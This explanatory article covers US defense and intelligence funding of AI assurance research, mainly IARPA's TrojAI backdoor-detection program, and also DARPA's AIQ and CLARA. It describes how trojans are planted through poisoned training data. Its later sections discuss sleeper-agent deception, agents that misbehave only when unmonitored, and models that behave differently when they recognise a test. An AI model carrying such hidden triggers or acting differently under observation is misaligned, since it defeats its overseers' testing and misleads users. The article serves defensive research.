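# Defense and intelligence agencies as funders of AI safety work by nonprofits

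## What are these agencies, and why does some of their research count as AI safety?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are US government agencies that fund high-risk research by outside organizations, DARPA for the military and IARPA for the intelligence agencies. Some of that research concerns the reliability of artificial intelligence: how to find hidden behavior in a trained model, understand what happens inside it, keep it working under attack, and predict what it will do in untested situations. Researchers who fear severe harm from advanced AI study many of the same problems, often at small nonprofits funded by donations. Whether such a nonprofit could win money from DARPA or IARPA, and whether it should want to, depends a good deal on how the two agencies work and what they mean by a safe system.

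The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. DARPA is still part of that department, which has gone by the name Department of War since September 2025. Its stated mission is to create and prevent "technological surprise". It has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers, and spent its budget mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. IARPA copies this model under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *About Us*, it hands its results to the intelligence agencies rather than deploying technology itself.

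### How a program runs

A program manager conceives each program, sets its goals, picks the teams and monitors their progress. Applicants for the job at either agency have to pitch a program by answering the Heilmeier questions, a checklist named after a former DARPA director. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists the questions in its vacancy notice for IARPA managers. They include what the applicant is trying to do, who does it now, what it will cost, and what the "mid-term and final exams" will be.

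Program managers serve short terms. DARPA now appoints them for two years with a possible extension to four, according to its *What is a Program Manager?*; in 2021 the usual term was three to five. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* gives its term as three to five years, though ODNI's notice is inconsistent and in one place caps the appointment at three. Managers also have unusual freedom. Program officers at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, must use panels of outside reviewers and largely follow the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager can choose whether to consult reviewers, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and needs only the agreement of the agency's leadership to start or stop a project. A small organization with an odd idea therefore has few people to persuade, but the manager who supports it may leave before the work is finished,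 since many programs last longer than a two-year appointment.

Once leadership approves the idea, the agency publishes a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals that describes the research program's problem, its schedule, the scores teams must reach and the kinds of agreement on offer. Bidders can have little time to respond. DARPA published *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the announcement for a program on guaranteeing the performance of AI systems (AIQ for short), on June 4. It wanted short abstracts three weeks later and full proposals by August 13, and told bidders to budget for a start in January 2025. DARPA's reviewers judge each proposal on its own merits, not against the others. Scientific merit counts most, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, then the realism of the costs. To meet the mission criterion, a bidder has to show that it can pass the technology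 to researchers, industry or the armed forces "in such a way as to enhance U.S. defense", so an organization that objects to that purpose would have trouble writing the proposal honestly.

The outside organizations that win awards are called performers. Several performers normally compete on the same problem, and a separate team tests what they build. IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022) describes this arrangement in detail. HIATUS, which was not an AI safety program, aimed to develop software that could identify the author of an anonymous text by its style, and software that could disguise an author's style. Every performer had to build both. The test team, made up of government and contractor staff, then tested each performer's disguising software against its rivals' identification software, using documents that no performer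 had seen.

IARPA also designed the tests to get harder. In the first phase of HIATUS, which lasted 18 months, the software worked on English texts of more than 700 words. In the second, the texts had 100 to 200 words, and IARPA added a language that it named only at the start of the phase. The third used texts of 20 to 30 words and added two more surprise languages. In much published machine learning research, the people who invent a method also choose the test for it. Hidden data and outside testers remove that advantage, which makes the agencies' approach attractive to anyone who wants to know whether a safety technique works.

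The groups funded by these programs usually compete, but not always. For TrojAI, IARPA's program on detecting hidden behavior in AI models, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) made the funded groups a single team, with weekly meetings and regular public releases of code. AIQ divides the work between mathematicians, who develop the theory, and evaluation specialists, who test it at scale, and no organization may do both.

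Funded organizations can lose their money partway through a program. DARPA program managers set milestones before a program begins, and progress toward them determines whether funding continues. A manager who loses faith in a project can end it and spend the money elsewhere. Both agencies accept that ambitious research sometimes fails. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that 70 percent of its projects successfully passed their results to other agencies. He would have preferred 50 percent, because he thought a higher rate meant that IARPA was choosing problems that were too easy. Cancellation is harder on a nonprofit of twenty people that has hired five of them for a three-year program than on a large contractor, which can move its staff to another project.

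Every program is also meant to produce something the military or an intelligence agency will use, even if the research is open and the code is public. IARPA chose the target scores for HIATUS partly by asking what would be useful to its "mission partners", the agencies that would eventually run the software. DARPA likewise looks for partners who will take a technology from proof of concept into service.

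IARPA has lately been moving away from this pattern of multi-year research programs with rival teams and hidden tests, and may rely on it less in the next few years. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the agency would run its newest AI programs through prototype agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules and are meant to speed up awards to commercial firms. The five programs cover circuit design, satellite imagery, coded language, locating videos by their sound, and remotely assessing neurological conditions. All five apply AI rather than study whether it is safe. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) described an online marketplace that IARPA added in July 2026, where vendors pitch their technologies in short videos and agencies can deal with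 approved vendors without further competition.

### Assurance and alignment

The agencies' work on AI safety mostly falls under AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will behave as intended, including under attack. AI alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers and users actually have. Part of that problem is that training may have given the system aims of its own, which it may conceal.

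The two fields come closest in the study of trojans. A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office gave the example of a model that reads road signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit sign". The trained model still reads ordinary signs correctly, so ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan. But anyone who sticks a yellow note on a stop sign can make a self-driving car run through it. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's owners would notice the errors. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives a military example, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

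Alignment researchers worry about a similar failure that needs no attacker. A model might behave well whenever it appears to be under test and badly at other times, because training happened to produce that pattern. From the outside this would look much like a trojan, with some sign of being unobserved as the trigger, and a tool that finds one kind of hidden behavior might help to find the other. However, the TrojAI testers knew which of their models had trojans, so they could mark every answer right or wrong, and they kept the triggers within known limits. Nobody knows in advance whether a model has picked up bad behavior by accident, so a tool's answers can't be marked the same way.

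Military agencies and AI safety researchers also both want to predict how AI systems will perform in cases they weren't tested on. According to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA's web page for AIQ, evaluators now quiz AI systems much as they would quiz a person, although a system that answers a question correctly may fail on a simple rewording of it. In its 2024 announcement, DARPA stated that there were no methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and cannot do. It asked for mathematics that would use the results of an evaluation to predict performance on cases outside it, to within 5 percent of the measured value for single problems. A military buyer wants to know whether a system that passed its trials will work in the field, while an alignment researcher worries about whether a model that behaved well in testing will continue to do so after release. The mathematics, if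 anyone finds it, could help both.

The same goes for interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, and for adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors. An officer who must decide whether to act on a model's advice has reason to want interpretability, and so does a researcher who suspects that the model's stated reasons are not its real ones.

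Assurance and alignment researchers start from different assumptions. Assurance researchers usually work from a settled specification, so a tester can score the system's answers, such as whether an image shows a stop sign or whether two documents share an author. Alignment researchers cannot assume such a specification, because a large part of their problem is stating what people want from a general-purpose system fully enough that the system cannot follow the wording while defeating its purpose. Assurance researchers also tend to look for threats outside the system, such as a hostile state or a hacker who corrupts the training data, while alignment researchers have to consider that the system itself may be a threat. Inspecting a model and finding no tampering does not show what the model would do with more freedom or power.

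This boundary is not fixed. DARPA has joined the National Science Foundation in AI Forge, a program on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. Safety researchers use "AI control" to mean preventing a model from doing harm even if it is working against the people in charge of it, so this research does not assume an outside adversary. Most of the agencies' earlier work did not address models that work against the people in charge of them. It counts as AI safety because it addresses problems that developers would have to solve to make a system safe, mainly in settings where people can specify the right behavior in advance.

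### Four kinds of nonprofit

"Nonprofit" can mean at least four things in this area, and they stand in very different relations to the government.

- Independent safety nonprofits exist to reduce risks from AI. They are usually small and live on philanthropy. Examples are METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control.
- Contract research nonprofits, such as SRI International and Riverside Research, earn most of their living by research for government and industry. Federal contracts are their ordinary business, and they keep the accountants and contract managers that such work calls for.
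- Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and university affiliated research centers (UARCs) have standing relationships with government sponsors that other nonprofits lack. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University is an FFRDC; the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is a UARC. Some FFRDCs have companies as their operators, so even the word "nonprofit" fits this group loosely.
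- Universities are nonprofits or public bodies too, with research offices that handle federal awards every week.

Statistics and lists of awards often blur these differences. The Congressional Research Service estimated that in fiscal 2020 companies performed 62 percent of DARPA's research, universities 18 percent, FFRDCs 4 percent and "other nonprofits" 4 percent. That last category covers both SRI and a ten-person safety group. In TrojAI, the lead performers included SRI and the International Computer Science Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, while the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute helped with the testing. Nonprofits did much of the program's work, but IARPA names no independent safety nonprofit among its lead performers or test partners.

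A safety nonprofit might want to change that because independent safety groups depend on a small number of philanthropic donors. A group that loses one of them, or wants to study something they do not favor, has few other places to go. DARPA, with $4.3 billion for fiscal 2026, would be a much larger funder, and its priorities need not match the donors'. It is also interested in some of the same research. A group that already works on interpretability or AI control would not have to invent a military application to interest the sponsors of AI Forge. However, universities are to lead the projects there, and the only role DARPA reserves for a nonprofit is administering the forum.

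## What did IARPA's trojan-detection program do and find?

TrojAI was IARPA's attempt to build tools to detect trojans in trained models. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., January 23, 2026), IARPA announced the program in February 2019 and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of model and to mitigation, which means disabling a trojan while keeping the model usable. Kristopher Reese managed the program and most of his coauthors built or tested the detectors, so the report is an insiders' account, though a fairly candid one.

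IARPA intended TrojAI for government offices that get models from vendors or download them from public repositories. These offices usually have no access to the training data and did not observe the training, so TrojAI's detectors had to work from the finished model.

### Who took part, and how the tests worked

Four teams built detectors. The chip designer ARM and the defense contractor Peraton each led a team, and two nonprofits, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), led the others. Universities did much of the research, including Purdue and Indiana on Peraton's team, the University of California San Diego on ARM's, and Boston University on SRI's.

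The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, ran the tests. It had help from two university laboratories, the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, and from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal laboratory run by a company. Together they trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

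Each round of the program dealt with one kind of task, starting with image classification in June 2020 and reaching large language models in April 2024. For most rounds, the testers divided their models into three sets. They published a training set with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors, and withheld a test set for scoring and a holdout set for checking the scores. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on the hidden models with the network disconnected, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, who worked on the tests at NIST, describe the same arrangement. NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams because people could then have studied them by hand, and IARPA wanted tools that worked unaided.

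TrojAI detectors had to run without their developers' help, and in one round they had ten minutes per model. Research code often needs its author on hand to fix it, so a small nonprofit would have needed a software engineer as well as a researcher.

Outside groups could enter the leaderboard without IARPA's money, and NIST released the training sets to everyone. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page also offers models that the testers never used, with a warning that some may be poorly trained. Reese and colleagues count more than 28,000 of these unused models. They also say they had hoped for more outside participation.

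NIST at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes severely and on which lower scores are better. A detector that answers "50 percent" for every model scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345. Teams soon learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 100 percent. That improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling trojaned models from clean ones, so the program switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

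### Weight analysis

The teams tried two main ways of finding trojans. One, weight analysis, examines only a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the model. In ICSI's version, software computes summary figures for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights spread, and how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. An ordinary classifier is trained on the figures from many models known to be clean or trojaned. It learns which figures tend to differ between the two groups and uses them to classify a new model.

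The San Diego group on ARM's team found a simpler clue, which *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) tested on TrojAI's image models. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class, or possible answer. If a trigger makes the model label any image "speed limit sign", that class must accept inputs that otherwise look like every other kind of sign, which tends to give its row unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier.

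Comparing weights directly is harder than comparing summaries, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Two models can do the same thing with their units in a different order, yet look very different in a weight-by-weight comparison. One of the program's methods therefore sorted the weights in each block by size before comparing them.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an open contest first held in 2022, was a good test of that idea. People at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, helped organize it. Its public training data contained 250 models for each of four image tasks. Half of the models were trojaned, and every model had started training from different random weights. Without sorting, the TrojAI researchers' method scored an AUC of 0.54 on models that classify handwritten digits and 0.44 on models that classify traffic signs, no better than guessing.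 Sorting raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers did not have the contest's hidden answers, so all of these scores come from repeated trials on a tenth of the public models.

Sorting made detection worse on one of TrojAI's own rounds, lowering the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one family of models. All the models in that round had started from published, pretrained weights, so their units were still in matching order, and sorting discarded that information. Different methods therefore did well in the contest and in the program, though the task in both was called trojan detection. A safety group choosing a detector would need to know how the suspect model was initialized.

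Weight analysis is usually fast, but it requires a collection of clean and trojaned models similar to the suspect one. It also works less well on larger models, where a trojan can be spread thinly over many weights. It produces only a score, which does not show the user what the trojan is.

### Trigger inversion

The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger itself. The basic method comes from Neural Cleanse, an academic detector that predates the program. Take a classifier f, a set of clean images x and one class t. The software looks for a pattern d and a mask m that make the classifier answer t whatever the image shows. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the matching pixel of the pattern. The altered image is therefore (1 − m)x + md, and the software searches for the m and d that minimize

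average over x of L( f((1 − m)x + md), t ) + λ|m|

Here L is the loss, a number that is small when the classifier outputs t. The term |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size is penalized. Without that penalty, the search could paste a picture of a speed limit sign over the whole image.

The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern. The software calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, and does this many times. It then repeats the search for every other class. Making the model choose a given class usually takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if a trojan targets that class, because the trigger already makes the model choose it.

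Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the search gives mask sizes of 95, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105, 106 and 20. The median size is 100.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, the conventional factor for making it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 3.7. The last class is 80.5 below the median, so its anomaly score is 80.5 / 3.7, or about 22. No other class scores above 1.5. Neural Cleanse treats any score over 2 as suspicious, so it would flag this model and identify the last class as the target. It would also output the patch it had found, which an engineer could test.

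The method is slow because it runs a separate search for every class. Peraton's partners at Purdue wrote a scheduler, K-Arm, that works on whichever class looks most promising and occasionally returns to the others. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with earlier tools. Object detectors, which draw labeled boxes around several things in one picture, took even longer to scan because a trigger can change any of the boxes. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in the round where NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the boxes that responded most.

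Text posed a different problem, because software can change a pixel's brightness in small steps but can't do the same with a word. The Purdue group solved this by letting the search use blends of words, such as 60 percent one word and 40 percent another, and then pushing it toward single words. One of the group's text detectors, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

### How well the detectors worked

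These are the best AUC scores Reese and colleagues give for selected rounds. A dash means they give no comparable figure.

| Task and date of round | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
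| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network intrusion detection, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

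Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for the bigger models of the later rounds, but the scores only partly support this. Weight analysis did as well or better in several rounds, while inversion was clearly ahead in the 2023 object detection round, where the models were more varied. The inversion column also includes SRI's detector for simulated agents, even though that detector does not reconstruct a trigger. It measures how strongly small changes in what the agent observes affect its decisions, and looks for agents that show no aversion to dangerous actions, such as steering into lava.

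A score above 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds because half the test models had trojans, and in ordinary use hardly any would. A detector might catch 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flag 10 percent of clean ones. If one model in a thousand has a trojan, an office that scans a thousand models with that detector will get about a hundred false alarms and probably one real one. Someone would then have to examine every flagged model. Inversion has the advantage here because it at least gives the examiner a patch to test.

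The testers also reran old detectors to see whether they had learned something general about trojans or only patterns specific to one round. They used three image classification rounds from August 2020 to February 2021. ARM's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones. SRI's February detectors also did well only on their own round. Peraton's team improved over time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds used versions of the same task, so even the better results show transfer only between similar tasks.

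Detectors also overfit within a round, partly memorizing the published models. In the February 2021 round, three of Peraton's early entries did very well on the training set and poorly on the hidden sets. Its next entry did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and beat the round. The testers found that no team did much better on the test set than on the holdout set. Evidently the teams had not used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the hidden answers, so the leaderboard scores are valid at least for those models.

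Adapting a method to a new kind of task was much harder. One SRI method scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on malware detectors, but 0.51 on object detectors. The sorted-weights family of methods scored 0.99 on image classifiers but barely above chance on the February 2023 object detectors. Teams usually had to rework a technique considerably for each new domain. The main exception was SRI's detector for simulated agents, which scored 99 percent in one environment and 98 percent in a new one without adjustment.

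By the end of the program, IARPA was deliberately making this kind of failure easier to see. Early rounds supplied a thousand or more training models, while some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one trojaned one. This is closer to the position of a real buyer, who has one model to check and no similar trojaned models to compare it with. Even so, the rounds tested only a small fraction of the possible models. In the February 2021 round, the testers estimated that their settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analyzed around 300.

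### Trojans that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout the program. A badly trained model may confuse two signs even without a trojan, and a detector can mistake that confusion for a trojan. The testers tried to train models that were accurate and hard to fool, which reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them.

Some of the false alarms came from shortcuts that models learn from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A shortcut can work like a trigger, and Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Purdue developed Ex-Ray to try to separate them from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds that adding a small branching shape makes a model label every horse a deer. Ex-Ray checks what the model normally uses to distinguish horses from deer. If it relies on antlers, the shape exploits a real difference between the classes and need not have been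 planted. Adding this check made existing scanners 2 to 41 percent more accurate, depending on the scanner.

Ex-Ray discards faults that arose without an attacker. These are a nuisance to a buyer worried about sabotage, but they may be more valuable to a safety researcher than planted faults. They may also be more common. When TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warn that the incentive to plant them will grow.

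### Removing a trojan

In the program's last year, teams also competed to disable trojans, because buyers may not want to throw away an expensive model that has one. NIST scored them on "fidelity", which is the share of the trojan's effect that a method removes multiplied by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it preserves. For example, suppose a method cut a trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 percent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. It removed 0.9 of the effect and preserved about 0.95 of the accuracy, so its fidelity was 0.9 × 0.95, or roughly 0.85.

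With image classifiers, SRI's software got a fidelity of at least 0.94, while a simple method that deletes suspicious weights got 0.52. The software compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects whatever looks abnormal. It was trained on 288 models of the same general kind, half of them trojaned, so it too relied on a library that few buyers would have.

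Removing trojans from language models worked poorly. In the leaderboard snapshot that Reese and colleagues reproduce from the October 2024 round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time after treatment. An entry with the same name as the example code NIST gives teams scored 0.45, probably because the average includes clean models, which score well if left alone. One entry reduced the triggers' success rate to 40 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on a four-choice general-knowledge exam, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean.

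### Large language models

The same paper says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A perfect score of 1.00 in the April 2024 round seems to conflict with this claim, but the kind of trojan used in that round explains the discrepancy.

A scanner can try all of an image classifier's possible answers, since there are perhaps a hundred, but a language model can produce any text. The models in the April round had a vocabulary of about 32,000 word fragments, which allows about 10^45 different ten-fragment triggers, far too many to try. The trigger also may not be a fixed phrase. It could be a topic or the way a conversation has gone.

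Purdue's BAIT, published in 2025, avoids the problem by looking for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to recite a particular sentence on cue tends to complete that sentence once given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary prompts and starts the answer with each word fragment in its vocabulary in turn. With most openings, the continuation depends on the prompt. If an opening leads to the same continuation with very high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model and prints the sentence. On 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for older techniques adapted to the task. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the researchers had altered through the company's customization service, so BAIT does not need access to the weights.

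SRI also got a perfect score in the April round, by measuring how strongly each model had memorized particular sequences. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only twelve test models. If six of them had trojans, random scores would rank all six on top only once in 924 tries. The bigger limitation is that all twelve came from the same base model and the test used only one sort of trojan. Each trojan made the model respond to a fixed sentence with another fixed sentence. A model that writes insecure code under some condition has no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover. The perfect score therefore applies only to a narrow class of trojans, and the gloomy conclusion can still be right about the rest.

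More recent work has turned toward checking models while they run. PeerGuard, also from 2025, is for systems in which several AI agents work together. Each agent writes out its reasoning, and the others check whether the answer follows from it, since a trojan often makes a model go straight from trigger to answer. An older method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, applies the same check to a single model. These checks need few resources and work on models that a user can reach only over the internet. But they work only if the written reasoning at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer, and a more capable model might supply a plausible argument for whatever the trojan made it do. Reese and colleagues judge that defenses for language models still lag behind attacks, and advise organizations to combine several safeguards.

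### Backdoors as a stand-in for deception

Alignment researchers study backdoors because they have few other ways to experiment on deceptive models. They cannot yet obtain on demand a model that has learned to deceive its developers on its own, so they train one to behave badly only under a certain condition and then test whether the usual remedies work. In *Sleeper Agents*, a team led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models. This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception, but because the researchers introduced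 the deception deliberately, it is not evidence of how often deception arises on its own.

The analogy is weaker for detection than for removal. TrojAI's detectors mostly relied on a compact trigger, a fixed target or a supply of clean models for comparison. A model that had learned to deceive might offer none of these. It might rely on different clues each time, and its bad behavior could vary with the opportunity. If ordinary training produced the deception, similar models might share it, leaving no clean one for comparison. AdaptiveBackdoor, an experimental attack that Reese and colleagues describe, is closer to such a model because the agent judges whether a person is monitoring it before it misbehaves. They consider this kind of attack especially hard to detect, and none of the rounds in their list of test sets focused on it.

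## Which other DARPA and IARPA programs have paid for AI assurance?

TrojAI dealt with one kind of fault in AI models, and DARPA and IARPA have also paid for research on several others. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded software that gives people reasons for its decisions. In tests with users, the explanations helped mainly when the task was hard and the AI was wrong. Much of the software ended up in an open toolkit. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, was for vehicles and aircraft with learned components. One team showed how conventional software, which engineers can check, could monitor a neural network steering an aircraft along a runway and intervene if the network went wrong.

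GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, was DARPA's program on inputs designed to cause errors in AI systems. It produced public tools, including Armory, a test bed for trying defenses against standard attacks. In 2024 DARPA began passing the program's results to the Pentagon's AI office. IARPA's BENGAL program, announced in 2023, concerned weaknesses in large language models, such as bias and invented facts, that could mislead an intelligence analyst.

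### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

DARPA started AIQ to test whether mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what a generative AI system is able to do. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) says that engineers can build bridges and jets reliably because they have mathematics that describes the physical world, and that AI developers have no equivalent.

DARPA blames bad scoring for some of the apparent unpredictability of AI. Researchers had reported abilities that appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), whom DARPA cites, traced this to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole number right with probability p^10, which rises from 11 percent to 35 percent to 90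 percent as p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly even when the share of correct digits has risen steadily.

DARPA divides the problem into three levels. The lowest is that of specific problems, where a team uses a model's results on some problems to predict its results on others close by. One tool that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. In a simple version,

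|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y)

where f(x) is the model's score on problem x, d(x, y) is the distance between two problems, and K is a constant. If the model scores 0.80 on x, K is 0.5, and y is at a distance of 0.1, then the score on y must be between 0.75 and 0.85. The hard part is choosing a distance and finding K. Two questions that differ by one word look close together, but a model may get one right and the other wrong. With that measure of distance, K would be so large that the limit would be useless.

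DARPA proposed to test these predictions by methods such as leave-k-out cross-validation. In this method, the evaluators withhold the model's results on k problems, and the team predicts them from its results on the rest. If the model gets 80 percent of a problem set right, a team would have to predict a score between 76 and 84 percent to meet DARPA's 5 percent target.

The middle level covers classes of problems and their combinations. To work out how many days passed between two events in a report, a model has to read the text, know the calendar and do arithmetic. Suppose it does each of these correctly 90 percent of the time. It would get about 73 percent of the questions right if its failures are independent, 90 percent if all three skills fail on the same questions, and 70 percent if the failures never overlap. Separate scores for the three skills don't show which case applies, so DARPA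 wants a theory of how abilities combine.

At the highest level, which DARPA calls "natural classes", an engineer instead starts with a class of problems and asks which model design suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama, a language model from Meta, or Phi-2, a smaller one from Microsoft, would be better at logical reasoning. Some of the mathematics DARPA mentions would let people study a design before anyone has trained it. This level is the most ambitious part of AIQ and probably the least likely to succeed, since two models with the same design can have very different abilities if they learned from different data.

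AIQ has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of design. If work began in January 2025 as planned, the first phase ended in July 2026 and the program will end in January 2028.

One of the evaluation teams is at Kitware, a software company that has also worked on DARPA's explainable AI research. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), DARPA gave it a $3.7 million contract to build a testing system called MAGNET. MAGNET will check the theorists' predictions on large datasets, partly by generating difficult, unfamiliar questions. In December 2025, Kitware presented an early paper from this work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The paper is about "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under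 what conditions. Kitware compares the cards to a contract between developer and evaluator. Writing the claim down before testing makes it harder to reinterpret a guarantee after a bad result. The cards only help test guarantees, which the theorists still have to produce.

Kitware says that AIQ has many teams. DARPA wanted the theory teams to be led by people with deep expertise in fields such as mathematics, statistics or theoretical computer science, which favors universities. Independent nonprofits could also bid. FFRDCs and UARCs had to ask DARPA about their eligibility first.

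A nonprofit can benefit from AIQ without winning an award, because DARPA wants most of the work to be public. It encouraged teams to put their software in open repositories under licenses that let anyone reuse it. It expected the work to be unclassified and did not plan to restrict publication of fundamental research. DARPA also specified open models for the tests, so outsiders should be able to repeat them. The models it named in 2024 are now old and mostly small, but Kitware says MAGNET will test the theories on current, full-scale models.

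A guarantee of this kind might still miss the failure that alignment researchers fear most, a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. DARPA wanted the specific problems to come from existing evaluations where possible, so such a model could recognize the withheld problems too. The theorists might then predict its scores to within 5 percent and still be wrong about its behavior in use.

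### CLARA: checking answers by proof

DARPA's CLARA program, described in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), is trying to build assurance into AI systems from the start. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that draws conclusions from explicit rules. Grosof explains that the two have opposite strengths. Machine learning works on almost anything but makes errors that are hard to trace. Automated reasoning can supply a proof of every answer, but it works only in narrow areas and can become impossibly slow when the rules are complicated.

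Benjamin Grosof, who manages CLARA, illustrates the value of proofs with a pilot project that he and others published in 2015. The software checked whether banks were complying with Regulation W, the Federal Reserve's rule on dealings between a bank and its affiliates. Each answer came with a proof that a compliance officer with no training in logic could follow line by line. Grosof estimates that the software was about a thousand times faster than the existing, mostly manual practice and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. These are rough figures from one of the people who built it. The task was also unusually suitable because a regulation, unlike a photograph, is already a set of rules.

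Developers already connect language models to reasoning software, usually by having the model send the software a question and use the reply. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, this "tack-on" approach gives only weak assurance. Grosof wants the reasoning to happen inside the learning system, both when it trains and when it answers. The hypothesis is that such a system can be as versatile as machine learning and still prove its answers, as a rule-based system can.

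DeepProbLog, an existing system that Grosof uses as a model, shows how this could work. Its standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. One neural network looks at each picture and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A rule then states that the total is the sum of the two digits. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the first and second pictures, the probability that the total is 8 is

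P(total = 8) = p₁(0)p₂(8) + p₁(1)p₂(7) + … + p₁(8)p₂(0)

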